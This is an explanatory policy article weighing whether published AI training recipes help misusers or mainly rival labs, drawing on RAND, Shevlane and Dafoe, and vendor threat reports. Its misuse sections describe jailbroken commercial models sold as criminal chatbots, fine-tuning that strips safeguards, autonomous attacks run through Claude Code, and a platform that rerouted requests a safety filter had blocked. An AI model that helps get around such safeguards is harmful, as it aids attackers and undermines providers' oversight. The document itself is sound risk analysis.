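# Whether publishing AI training methods helps malicious actors or mainly well-resourced rival labs

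## What is a training method, and who could use a published one?

A training method is any technique or design choice that developers use to build an AI model, such as the shape of the network, its learning rate, the mix of text it learns from, or the way a program scores its attempts at a task. Many companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) keep these choices secret, usually citing competition and safety. OpenAI gave both reasons in 2023 when it withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, data and training method. Critics accept the competition argument but reject the safety one. They argue that people who want to misuse AI take a model that already exists and could not afford to train their own, so a published method helps only other laboratories. Whether they are right depends on what a published method contains and who has the means to use it.

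### One model from data to release

The largest of the K2-Horizon models is a good example because its developers disclosed almost everything about it. MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, announced the six models in September with their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), code, training data and methodology. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the work stage by stage. The largest model has about 375 billion weights, also called parameters.

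Work on a model begins with data. The K2 Team gathered web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, and also produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then chose the data mixture, meaning the proportions of each kind and the rules for what to leave out. It compared candidate mixtures by forecasting how a full-sized model trained on each would score on benchmarks, and settled on one heavy in web text. A developer can name the kinds of source it used, give the proportions, describe the filters, or release the text itself. The K2 Team did all four. It published 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code that made it, which it considers the part of the work that open releases most rarely include.

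The architecture comes next, and a page of figures is enough for another engineer to set up an untrained network of the same design. The 375-billion-parameter model has 61 layers, most of which contain 192 small sub-networks called experts. A router picks eight experts for each token, so only about 23 billion parameters are used at a time. For three of the smaller models, the K2 Team itself did something similar, reusing the depth, width and attention layout of the published Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

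Then comes pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage. The network processes the text and learns to predict the next token, and an algorithm called the optimiser nudges the weights after each batch to make the next predictions a little better. The optimiser's settings look like trivia, but finding them takes work. Take the learning rate, which governs how far each nudge goes. The K2 Team trained small models at many different rates and found that the best rate, η, fell roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters, N:

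η ∝ 1/√N

A model four times as large therefore needs a learning rate about half as high. The team ran separate trials to choose the batch size. It started from a target of 67 million tokens per step, close to the 63 million of DeepSeek-V3, another published Chinese model. It then trained three small models, each with a proportionately scaled-down batch and with one about half that size, trying nine learning rates for each combination, or 54 runs in total. The smaller batch cut the error on the training text by between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent. On held-out text the improvement was much smaller, and one of the three models did slightly worse. The team still decided to halve the batch size. Anyone who reads the report gets that number without having to run the trials, but it is only a starting point for a model of another size or one trained on other data.

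A company that wants to hide how much compute it used to train a model also has to hide the model's size or the amount of training data, because anyone who knows both can estimate the compute. A common rule of thumb puts training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, at six per active parameter per token. The largest K2-Horizon model has 23.6 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

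The K2 Team follows this with what it calls mid-training, which uses about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and also accustoms the model to much longer documents. The last stage is post-training. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says this stage refines the pre-trained model, which already has broad knowledge, mainly through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and reinforcement learning (RL). For RL, the K2 Team made five copies of the model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each copy attempts tasks in a sandbox, with a search engine or with a simulated user. A grader, which the team calls a "verifier", scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team then merged the copies into one model, which takes a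 few minutes, and fine-tuned it on examples aimed at the remaining gaps.

A post-training recipe can include the tasks, the graders, the algorithm, the order of the steps, and the failures. When the K2 Team applied its mathematics RL to its smallest model, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed, and the team avoided the problem by alternating mathematics with coding. Knowing about a failure like this may help another team as much as knowing a setting that worked.

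*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives cost figures for an equally open but smaller model, with 32 billion parameters. Training and evaluating it took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training and mid-training took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine. The sum mostly covers running a recipe that the team had already worked out on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Someone who copied the recipe would still pay roughly $2.75 million, but would be spared much of the search that came before it. They would still have to do some searching, because there is too little theory to predict which post-training settings suit a given base model. Ettinger and colleagues had to repeat their own post-training stages with different settings for this reason.

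### Recipe, weights and API access

The word "open" covers releases that provide very different things. A recipe is the full set of training methods and settings behind one model, in enough detail to follow. The weights are the file that training produces, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter. An API gives customers paid remote access to a model on the host's machines, so the host can monitor their use and cut them off.

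Meta's Muse Spark Open is an example of the last two. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* reported in October 2026 that anyone could download the weights and run them on two linked Mac Studio desktop computers. Several hosting companies also offer the model through an API. They can cut off a customer's access, but not the access of someone who has downloaded the weights. For this reason, Meta gave the model extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when it runs without outside guardrails. Users can't learn how to train such a model from either the weights or the API.

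Developers combine these disclosures in different ways. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* contrasts the K2-Horizon release with those of Chinese developers, who publish weights but explain little of how they made them, and with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish neither. Ai2, the non-profit institute behind Olmo, complained in November 2026 that researchers often get the final weights without the data, the code or the intermediate versions. The European Open Source AI Index has separate entries for a model's data, weights, training code and documentation.

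Publishing a model's weights also reveals part of the recipe, especially the architecture, because nobody can run the model without knowing the network's structure. API access can let a developer copy some of a model's capability without learning the recipe, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

The important contrast in the dispute over secrecy is between a model's weights and the method used to train it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND Corporation report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares what a thief would gain from each. Stolen weights provide a capability at once, with no further research, whereas a stolen method provides what the report calls a "generative advantage", because its holder can apply it to successive generations of models. To do so, the holder also needs chips, data and engineers, without which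 the method may be worth little. The report is about theft, but publication gives the same information to would-be thieves and to many other people.

### Three classes of know-how

RAND's term "algorithmic insight" is somewhat wider than "training method". It takes in any novel technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, including ways of running a finished model. It leaves out weights, raw datasets, computing power and whatever is already general knowledge in the field. A clever way of filtering web pages counts, then, and the filtered pages do not. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide these insights by the point at which they apply:

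- **Pre-training and training-time insights** change what developers train or how they train it. One example is the finding that, for a fixed amount of compute, it often pays to train a smaller model on more data.
- **Post-training insights** improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then moves the model towards the kind they prefer.
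- **Inference and deployment insights** make a finished model cheaper to run or better in use. Quantisation, for instance, stores each weight with less precision, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.

Methods don't always fit neatly into one class. RAND lists distillation under deployment in one place and under training in another, and puts chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to reason step by step) under both post-training and inference. The resources a method requires matter more than its label, because improving a downloaded model takes far fewer than building one from scratch.

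Some insights also take much longer to explain than others. Some training pipelines run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, can be explained in a casual conversation. A company can therefore reveal something valuable in a single paragraph, and the length of a publication is a poor guide to how much it gives away.

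### Uplift

How much a disclosure helps someone depends on what they could already do. Uplift is the difference between what an actor can do with a piece of information and what they could have done without it.

The learning-rate rule above shows that uplift does not simply grow with wealth. The rule helps a team that has the chips to train a large model but lacks experience, because the team can now skip most of the trials. A person with one laptop gains nothing from it because they have no large model to train. A laboratory that has already run its own trials gains at most some reassurance about its results.

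Everyone's capability without the secret also rises whenever somebody releases a stronger open-weight model or independently rediscovers the secret. The timing of rediscovery is hard to predict. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some insights to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. An estimate of uplift made in one year may be badly wrong the next.

### Who the readers are

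RAND grades adversaries by the resources they can put into a single operation to steal secrets, using a scale from an earlier report on protecting model weights.

| Level | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
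| 3 | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders |
| 4 | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

These budgets are for a single break-in and are a poor guide to a group's total means, so some groups at level 3 may still be able to afford the $2.75 million for Olmo 3. The order of the actors is still useful, with individuals at the bottom, criminal and terrorist groups above them, and states at the top.

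Nobody needs to steal a published method, however, and most of its readers mean no harm, so the scale needs more groups in the middle, starting with small developers. ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model* describes a cloud-computing company that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on European supercomputers. Its chief executive, Octave Klaba, claims that training know-how has become widely accessible and that the cost of training has fallen twentyfold in three years. He has a product to promote and the figure is his own, but his company did train the model. Rival labs rank above such firms because they have the compute and staff to train large models themselves. They range from institutes like Ai2, with about a thousand chips, to companies the size of Meta.

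Ranking actors by resources doesn't show what they intend. A lone fraudster is malicious but has little money, while a student fine-tuning a small model for a thesis has neither malice nor money. Meta has enormous resources, and its interest in publication is commercial. The critics' argument assumes that malicious actors are poor and that wealthy ones are ordinary rivals, which is true in many real cases. States are the exception, because the same government can fund an open research institute, a national computing centre and an intelligence service that attacks its neighbours. A state that means harm may well be able to follow a full pre-training recipe, even if a criminal gang could not afford to.

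## Why do some argue that publishing recipes adds little to misuse?

The argument that secrecy about training methods protects companies and not the public grew out of two decisions by OpenAI. In 2019 the company described its method for GPT-2 but withheld the model, while in 2023 it sold access to GPT-4 without disclosing how it was trained.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, although it still published most of its research at the time. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually coherent paragraphs. The company released a technical paper and a much smaller version that anyone could download, but withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code. It feared that people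 would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and phishing messages, and it did not mention competition. It also admitted that some researchers could already reproduce the work. By withholding the model, it hoped to keep the number of such groups small at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger and larger versions of GPT-2, ending with the full model in November. Before the full release, two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version, partly to show that a malicious actor could have done the same. A student in Munich also replicated it but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers.

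Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI's monitoring of public forums had found discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people who showed little technical understanding, but no significant attempt to do it. They acknowledged that they could see little of what state-sponsored groups were doing, so this is decent evidence about amateurs and spammers but poor evidence about states. They also gave up on secrecy for this model because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, so motivated actors could rebuild the large one. Their reasoning assumed that a published method could help an attacker.

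OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives both reasons for secrecy, competition and safety, in a single clause, without matching either to any particular detail. It does contain some information about the method. GPT-4 is a transformer, its training text was partly public and partly licensed, and OpenAI fine-tuned it with human feedback. The company also explained how it had forecast GPT-4's final error, L, from much smaller models. It fitted a curve to their results,

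L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is training compute and a, b and c are constants, and extended the curve to GPT-4's size. The smaller models had used as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A rival could learn from this that such forecasts work, but the accompanying chart expresses compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so the absolute amount stays hidden.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was clearer about which reason came first when James Vincent of The Verge interviewed him the next day. In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent quotes him as calling safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and that many other companies wanted to build the same thing. He expected safety to matter more once models became powerful enough to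 make great harm easy, and he called OpenAI's earlier openness a plain mistake. Most of these remarks concerned releasing models rather than describing how to train them, but Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, reports his view that safety would eventually require limits on information about how companies create their models. Neither interview includes an explanation of how a malicious reader would use that information to cause harm.

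Schmidt (2023), who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic AI, argued in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* that nobody outside OpenAI could judge GPT-4's biases, or decide where not to use it, without knowing what text it was trained on. Schmidt also suspected a third motive for the secrecy, since people will find it harder to sue a company for using their work without permission if its training data is secret. When Vincent raised the legal point with Sutskever, Sutskever replied that training data "is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters.

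William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, accepted OpenAI's commercial reason for secrecy. He told VentureBeat that companies such as Anthropic had replicated many of OpenAI's results because they knew the recipe, and that OpenAI wanted to prevent that from happening again. He believed that people at OpenAI did worry about harm, but he thought this decision was about copying. He worried that outside researchers would be unable to audit the model or suggest a fix when it went wrong.

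People still disagree about whether AI training methods should be published. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a system in which the best researchers can reach the frontier only by joining a few secretive labs. "Safety is not secrecy," he writes. "Safety is error correction." By contrast, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, says governments and developers may have to restrict the publication of high-risk "algorithmic secrets" to prevent misuse, because such secrets could let people train powerful models with fewer resources. It lists the laws on classified information and secret inventions as possible precedents. It also concedes that developers increasingly leave such insights unpublished for commercial reasons, so such a restriction would often cover information that companies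 already withhold.

### The objection, premise by premise

None of these critics sets out the whole case against the safety reason. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Malicious actors get their AI capability from models that already exist, by downloading weights or using an API.
2. They lack the compute and the staff to act on a recipe.
3. A published recipe therefore gives them almost no uplift.
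4. Rival labs do have the means to act on a recipe.

Conclusion: secrecy about methods protects a company's market position, not the public.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical, so readers can check them against records of misuse, the cost of training, and how quickly labs copy each other. Premise 4 is the best supported of the three. Falcon's account supports it, and OpenAI relied on it too, since a company has no competitive reason to hide a recipe that its competitors couldn't follow.

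Premise 1 describes what malicious actors have done so far. Even if every recorded case involved someone else's model, that would mainly reflect what was convenient at the time. A determined group might act differently if the models it wanted were available only through closely monitored APIs.

Premise 2 is plausible for a criminal gang and a model the size of the largest K2-Horizon, but it was already false for GPT-2 in 2019, when two master's students could follow the published description. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that by the time a poorly funded group can afford to follow a recipe, somebody has usually released a better model for free, so the group has no reason to train its own. This reply works well for general-purpose chatbots. It works less well for narrower kinds of AI, where training can cost far less than it does for a large language model and where nobody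 may have released a model that does what the attacker wants.

The phrase "act on a recipe" is also ambiguous. It suggests training a model from scratch, but a recipe has many parts, and some cost little to use. Under premise 1, malicious actors already have a downloaded model, so they can skip pre-training and go straight to the post-training methods, which RAND singles out as a way for small teams or even individuals to strengthen public models. For these methods, premise 3 doesn't follow from the earlier premises.

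The argument also covers only direct help. If a rival lab uses a published method to build a better model and then releases the weights, malicious actors who could never have followed the recipe can download the model. Premises 1 and 4 make this more likely, since together they imply that rival labs can use recipes and that malicious actors use whatever models they can get. The conclusion therefore depends on a further premise, that what rival labs gain does not reach malicious actors later.

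Sutskever's ranking of the reasons is good evidence that OpenAI was thinking mainly about competitors in March 2023, but a company's motives for withholding information don't settle whether that information is dangerous. A company may withhold dangerous information for selfish reasons or sincerely cite safety while withholding something harmless.

### Who can find a method, and who can use it

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a more careful way to judge a publication, which is to compare how much it helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent it. Both sides in the earlier GPT-2 dispute had borrowed their ideas from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to know whether those ideas fitted AI. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents, arms races or the ordinary benefits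 of science, so finding that a paper does more to help people cause harm than prevent it is not enough to show that it should stay unpublished.

How much publication helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Researchers often add that somebody else will publish the same thing soon, but Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count this, because every researcher in the field could say it. They suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question is awkward for AI developers, because any of them could now say that their recipe adds little to those of K2-Horizon and Olmo.

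A publication helps attackers only if it tells them something they didn't know and they can use it. They have to find it and understand it, and they may need much more than the publication itself. The people who gain most are therefore capable enough to apply the knowledge but not capable enough to have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. Its boundaries depend on the kind of knowledge. Even very capable organisations gain from reading an idea that only a handful of scientists could have had. If the knowledge takes hardly any skill to use, as with a ready-made program for breaking into computers, the zone includes amateurs.

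Different parts of a single AI release can help quite different actors. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a strong scientific insight to help highly capable actors who had just missed it. They expect code to help less capable actors, since experts could write their own from the paper. Weights are especially useful to people who can't pay for training. This fits premises 3 and 4 fairly well, at least for an expensive pre-training recipe.

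States are harder to classify. A state with excellent researchers might discover the method itself, so publication would only save it time, while one with plenty of chips but less experience could be able to use the method but not discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, since many others have less talent and compute. The critics make the opposite mistake when they treat the poorest attackers as typical.

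RAND's point that a stolen method is of little use without chips, data and engineers fits the Goldilocks zone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. An adversary who obtained the technique before its publication would not have had a model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it was able to train from then on. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched leading American models on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the compute, at least partly through better methods. DeepSeek was well funded, though, as analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

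Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add two qualifications. A thief who can't use a recipe might sell it to somebody who can, or might use it to fill a particular gap in what they can already do. The first matters much less once a recipe is public, because nobody will pay a thief for something they can read for free, but publication still gives the recipe to the rich buyer and to everyone else in that position. The second applies just as much to a published recipe as to a stolen one. A group that already runs a capable downloaded model may need only a few pages of a long report, even if it could never afford to use the rest.

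### What defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders would have had the knowledge anyway, whether they can apply it, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere. A programmer can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates then carry the repair to millions of machines. But many misuses of AI exploit social habits. In an example Shevlane and Dafoe give, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, which a software update cannot change.

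For these reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. This was a reasoned guess based on a few examples, mostly of AI that imitates people, and they did not measure anything. It is still a fair warning to anyone who argues that AI should be open because openness worked for software. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) uses the same history to make a narrower point. Companies once argued that transparency about security would destroy the incentive to innovate, but transparency grew and does not seem to have crippled the industry. That weakens the commercial case for secrecy but has little bearing on misuse.

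The harm comes from what people do with a finished model, not from the recipe itself. To catch machine-written spam, a defender needs samples of the spam or the model that writes it, and a description of how that model was trained would help less. OpenAI published the weights and code of the largest GPT-2 partly to help others detect its output. Even so, the University of Washington team behind Grover, a fake-news generator built for research, found that articles that got past its own detector were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector could train on many of them.

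Safety researchers and auditors gain much more from a recipe, because they want to know why a model behaves as it does. Schmidt told Vincent that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car whose training had included no snow. An auditor could find that gap by testing only if they thought to test in snow, but a good description of the training data would reveal it directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research has shown that developers can prevent a model from acquiring some harmful capabilities, such as knowledge about biological threats, by filtering its training data. Outsiders who don't know what a company filtered have a harder time assessing how its data affects the model's safety.

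Not all of this requires publication. In 2023, OpenAI promised to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific openness, and said it was committed to independent auditing. Sutskever saw some merit in the idea that more people studying a model would help with safeguards, and OpenAI had given certain academic institutions access to its systems for that purpose. Private access of this kind could let an auditor see the whole recipe without revealing any of it to malicious actors. Its weakness is that the company chooses the auditors. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but told Vincent that individual companies shouldn't make these decisions and that independent third parties should have a larger role.

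Private access also can't help when other developers need the method themselves. A technique for filtering dangerous biology out of training data does the most good if every lab that releases weights adopts it, and labs can't do that unless they know about it. In this case the public benefits when a rival lab gains the technique, which the critics' argument allows for and the usual defence of secrecy does not. The publication can still leave out the learning rates, batch sizes and hardware tricks that would help a rival train a stronger model, and auditors would rarely need those details.

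## Which models do malicious users run on?

According to premise 1, malicious actors get their AI capability from existing models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regularly publish reports on people they catch misusing their services, and Google also investigates hacked networks. The cases below, from reports published between August 2025 and November 2026, fit the premise well. Spies, thieves, fraudsters and propagandists all used language models that somebody else had trained, and none of the cases involves a criminal or terrorist group pre-training its own. The evidence is weaker for people who run downloaded models on their own machines, because the companies seldom see them.

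### Misuse of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign called GTG-1002, in which a suspected state-sponsored group used the company's model, Claude, to conduct attacks with little human help. According to AI CERTs, a company that certifies AI skills, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code carried out up to 90 per cent of the tactical steps. Some researchers urged caution because there was little independent confirmation.

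The group had built software around Claude that automated each stage of an attack. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic's investigators found the same approach among every class of actor they examined. Anyone can now download frameworks that do much the same job. In RAND's terms, this is know-how about deploying a finished model. It plainly helps malicious actors, so some AI publications do too, but a company can't stop it spreading by keeping its training methods secret.

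Google's reports describe similar users. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that groups linked to North Korea, Iran, China and Russia used Google's Gemini model to research targets, write phishing messages and get help with code. By Google's September report, some of these groups had moved on to building automated attack tools, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

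OpenAI's cases involve deception more than hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes cases of romance scams and covert influence campaigns. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) also mentions fake legal services and a state-linked harassment effort, and reports that the people responsible used ChatGPT and related API access.

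The table lists selected cases from the three companies. As far as the companies report, none of the actors in these cases trained a language model.

| Who acted | Purpose | Model and access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Espionage, mainly against Ukraine and European governments | Claude, through Claude Code | Anthropic |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Espionage and the search for unknown software flaws | Claude, through accounts that Anthropic later banned | Anthropic |
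| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Data theft and extortion | Claude, partly with access stolen from victims | Anthropic |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Attacks on political parties, media and think tanks | Claude, entirely with stolen access | Anthropic |
| App studio based in China | Fake dating profiles | Claude for conversation and two other models for narrower jobs, through resellers | Anthropic |
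| APT42, backed by Iran's government | Research on targets, phishing and malware | Gemini, among other models | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Espionage group linked to China | Attack scripts and phishing messages | Claude, Gemini or Codex, through a tool for switching between them | Help Net Security |
| Scammers and influence operators | Fraud and propaganda | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | Help Net Security |

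The hacktivist's case shows how much one person could do with a rented or, in this case, stolen model. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The hacktivist also combined tens of millions of leaked records into a search engine so that others could look up supporters of a political movement by name. Someone like this would be near the bottom of RAND's scale in staff and probably in money. A pre-training recipe would not have helped the operation.

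Other misusers got much less from AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient and free of errors. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles, but most of those that Anthropic identified attracted few real readers. These groups were limited by their ability to find an audience or victims, which a better model would not necessarily have improved.

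Hackers' use of AI advanced quickly during 2026. In February, Google had not seen state hackers or propagandists gain any capability that fundamentally changed the threat. In September, it had still not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* reports that by November, Google had found attackers using language models to automate every step from finding a flaw to breaking in. In an August campaign, attackers had used language models to help target hundreds of organisations. Better models and frameworks are enough to explain this rise, even if attackers did no training of their own.

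Attackers can give a model specialist knowledge without training it. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes hackers experimenting with a Claude plug-in that held a digest of more than 85,000 real software vulnerabilities. The model could draw on these examples while it examined new code, which made it behave more like an experienced analyst. A developer might otherwise try to get this effect by fine-tuning, which takes more work and requires either the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning.

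The organisations that did train large models in these reports were AI companies. Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of covertly distilling Claude, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in making the accusation, but Google found a similar pattern. During 2025, Google traced attempts to copy Gemini's abilities to private companies and researchers, and saw no direct attacks on its models from the state hacking groups and propagandists it tracks.

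### Stolen and resold access

According to Help Net Security, Google considers the cost of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. Many avoid the cost by stealing API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid model on its owner's account. The hacktivist used stolen keys for a month. A ShinyHunters affiliate used a key stolen from one victim to attack others for about three weeks. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that Google has also found a trade in unauthorised access to powerful models, which it calls "LLMjacking".

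Other users go through resellers. The dating-app studio obtained Claude this way, getting around Anthropic's ban on customers in China. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk with at least 25,000 people. It also hired real people for video calls to reassure users who became suspicious.

People who steal access to a chatbot aren't always short of money, so the theft doesn't show that they couldn't pay for a training run. A stolen key also hides who is using it, because the provider's records point to its rightful owner. One Russian-speaking criminal group in Anthropic's report had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen in a single break-in. The upper figure is not far below what Olmo 3 cost to train, although Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

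That group is a good test of premise 1 because it wanted a better model than it had. It broke into an AI vendor, stole the vendor's API keys for several providers, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It was trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and the more than a dozen routes it tried all failed. Although the group was unusually interested in advanced AI, it tried to steal access to another company's model.

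### Criminal chatbots

Sellers on criminal forums have offered chatbots supposedly made for crime since at least 2023, when WormGPT appeared. A seller who had trained such a model from scratch would be an important exception to premise 1. But sellers have an obvious reason to exaggerate, since customers who knew the product was a renamed ordinary model could get the same thing more cheaply.

The sellers of Xanthorox, a recent example, claimed that it was an independent model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on commercial APIs. The sellers had jailbroken the models behind those APIs, meaning they had found ways around the models' safety rules. They also used open-source software that connects a model to other programs. Xanthorox's customers were therefore paying for other companies' models, and those companies could in principle detect the traffic and cut it off.

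Buyers can't easily check which model they are getting. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. An advertisement for a criminal chatbot is therefore very poor evidence that anyone has trained one.

Some criminal tools do involve training, however. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites 2025 research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. It also reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that adapted image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The people who adapted these models used post-training methods, but somebody else had pre-trained them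 all, so they still fit premise 1.

### Downloaded models

Hackers also run open-weight models themselves. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that suspected operators from UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, installed one inside cloud systems they had already broken into. This used the victims' computing power and reduced the chance that an outsider would notice. A group can therefore run a model privately without owning suitable hardware. Training a large model this way would be much harder, because it would take thousands of times more computing power and give the systems' owners weeks to notice.

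Attackers also combine downloaded models with commercial ones. Google found a hacking framework, whose operator apparently targeted French websites, that could use several language models, some running locally and others through outside providers. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*, a summary of Google's November 2025 report, lists malware, from groups linked to Russia and North Korea, that used models such as Gemini and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder.

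The better the free models are, the less reason attackers have to train their own. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap at 4 months in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. These are estimates of general capability, so the gap for a particular kind of attack could be larger or smaller.

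A gap of a few months supports the view that a poorly funded group has no reason to pre-train a model when it can download a better one for free. This is a stronger argument than the lack of known cases because it explains the lack and would hold even if the companies monitored poorly.

The argument depends on companies continuing to release strong models. If they stopped, people could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the best closed ones. Pre-training might then become more attractive to a group that could afford it. The argument is also weaker for models whose developers filtered the relevant knowledge out of the training data. Casper and colleagues note evidence that removing whole scientific fields makes the missing capability harder to restore later.

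### How much the companies can see

The threat reports are a biased sample. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, all of them on its own services. The company also chose its published case studies because they were notable or new, and it says they aren't typical. We can learn very little from such cases about the proportion of malicious users who prefer open-weight models. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally monitor downloaded models, so this proportion is hard to estimate by any method.

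Even when a company discovers an attack, it may not know which model the attacker used. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that criminals had planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Based on the style of their code, Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw. It didn't think the model was Gemini, but it couldn't say which one it was. The case is still useful because Google's investigation started with the attack rather than an account. Evidence from hacked networks can expose users of downloaded models, as it did with UNC6508, which reduces the bias in the companies' records but doesn't remove it.

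Malicious users may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. These requests included surveillance work by a user whom Anthropic judged to be linked to the Chinese military. The user had chosen a Chinese model, and Anthropic learned of the work only because Moonshot had forwarded the requests. It's reasonable to suspect that many similar requests never leave Chinese companies' own systems.

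The biology cases in Anthropic's report offer some evidence on whether people would start training models if the existing ones became less accessible. They involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm, but some were determined to get around its restrictions. In May 2026, the company's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers sent such blocked requests to a competitor's more permissive model. After Anthropic banned their accounts, they regained access within days.

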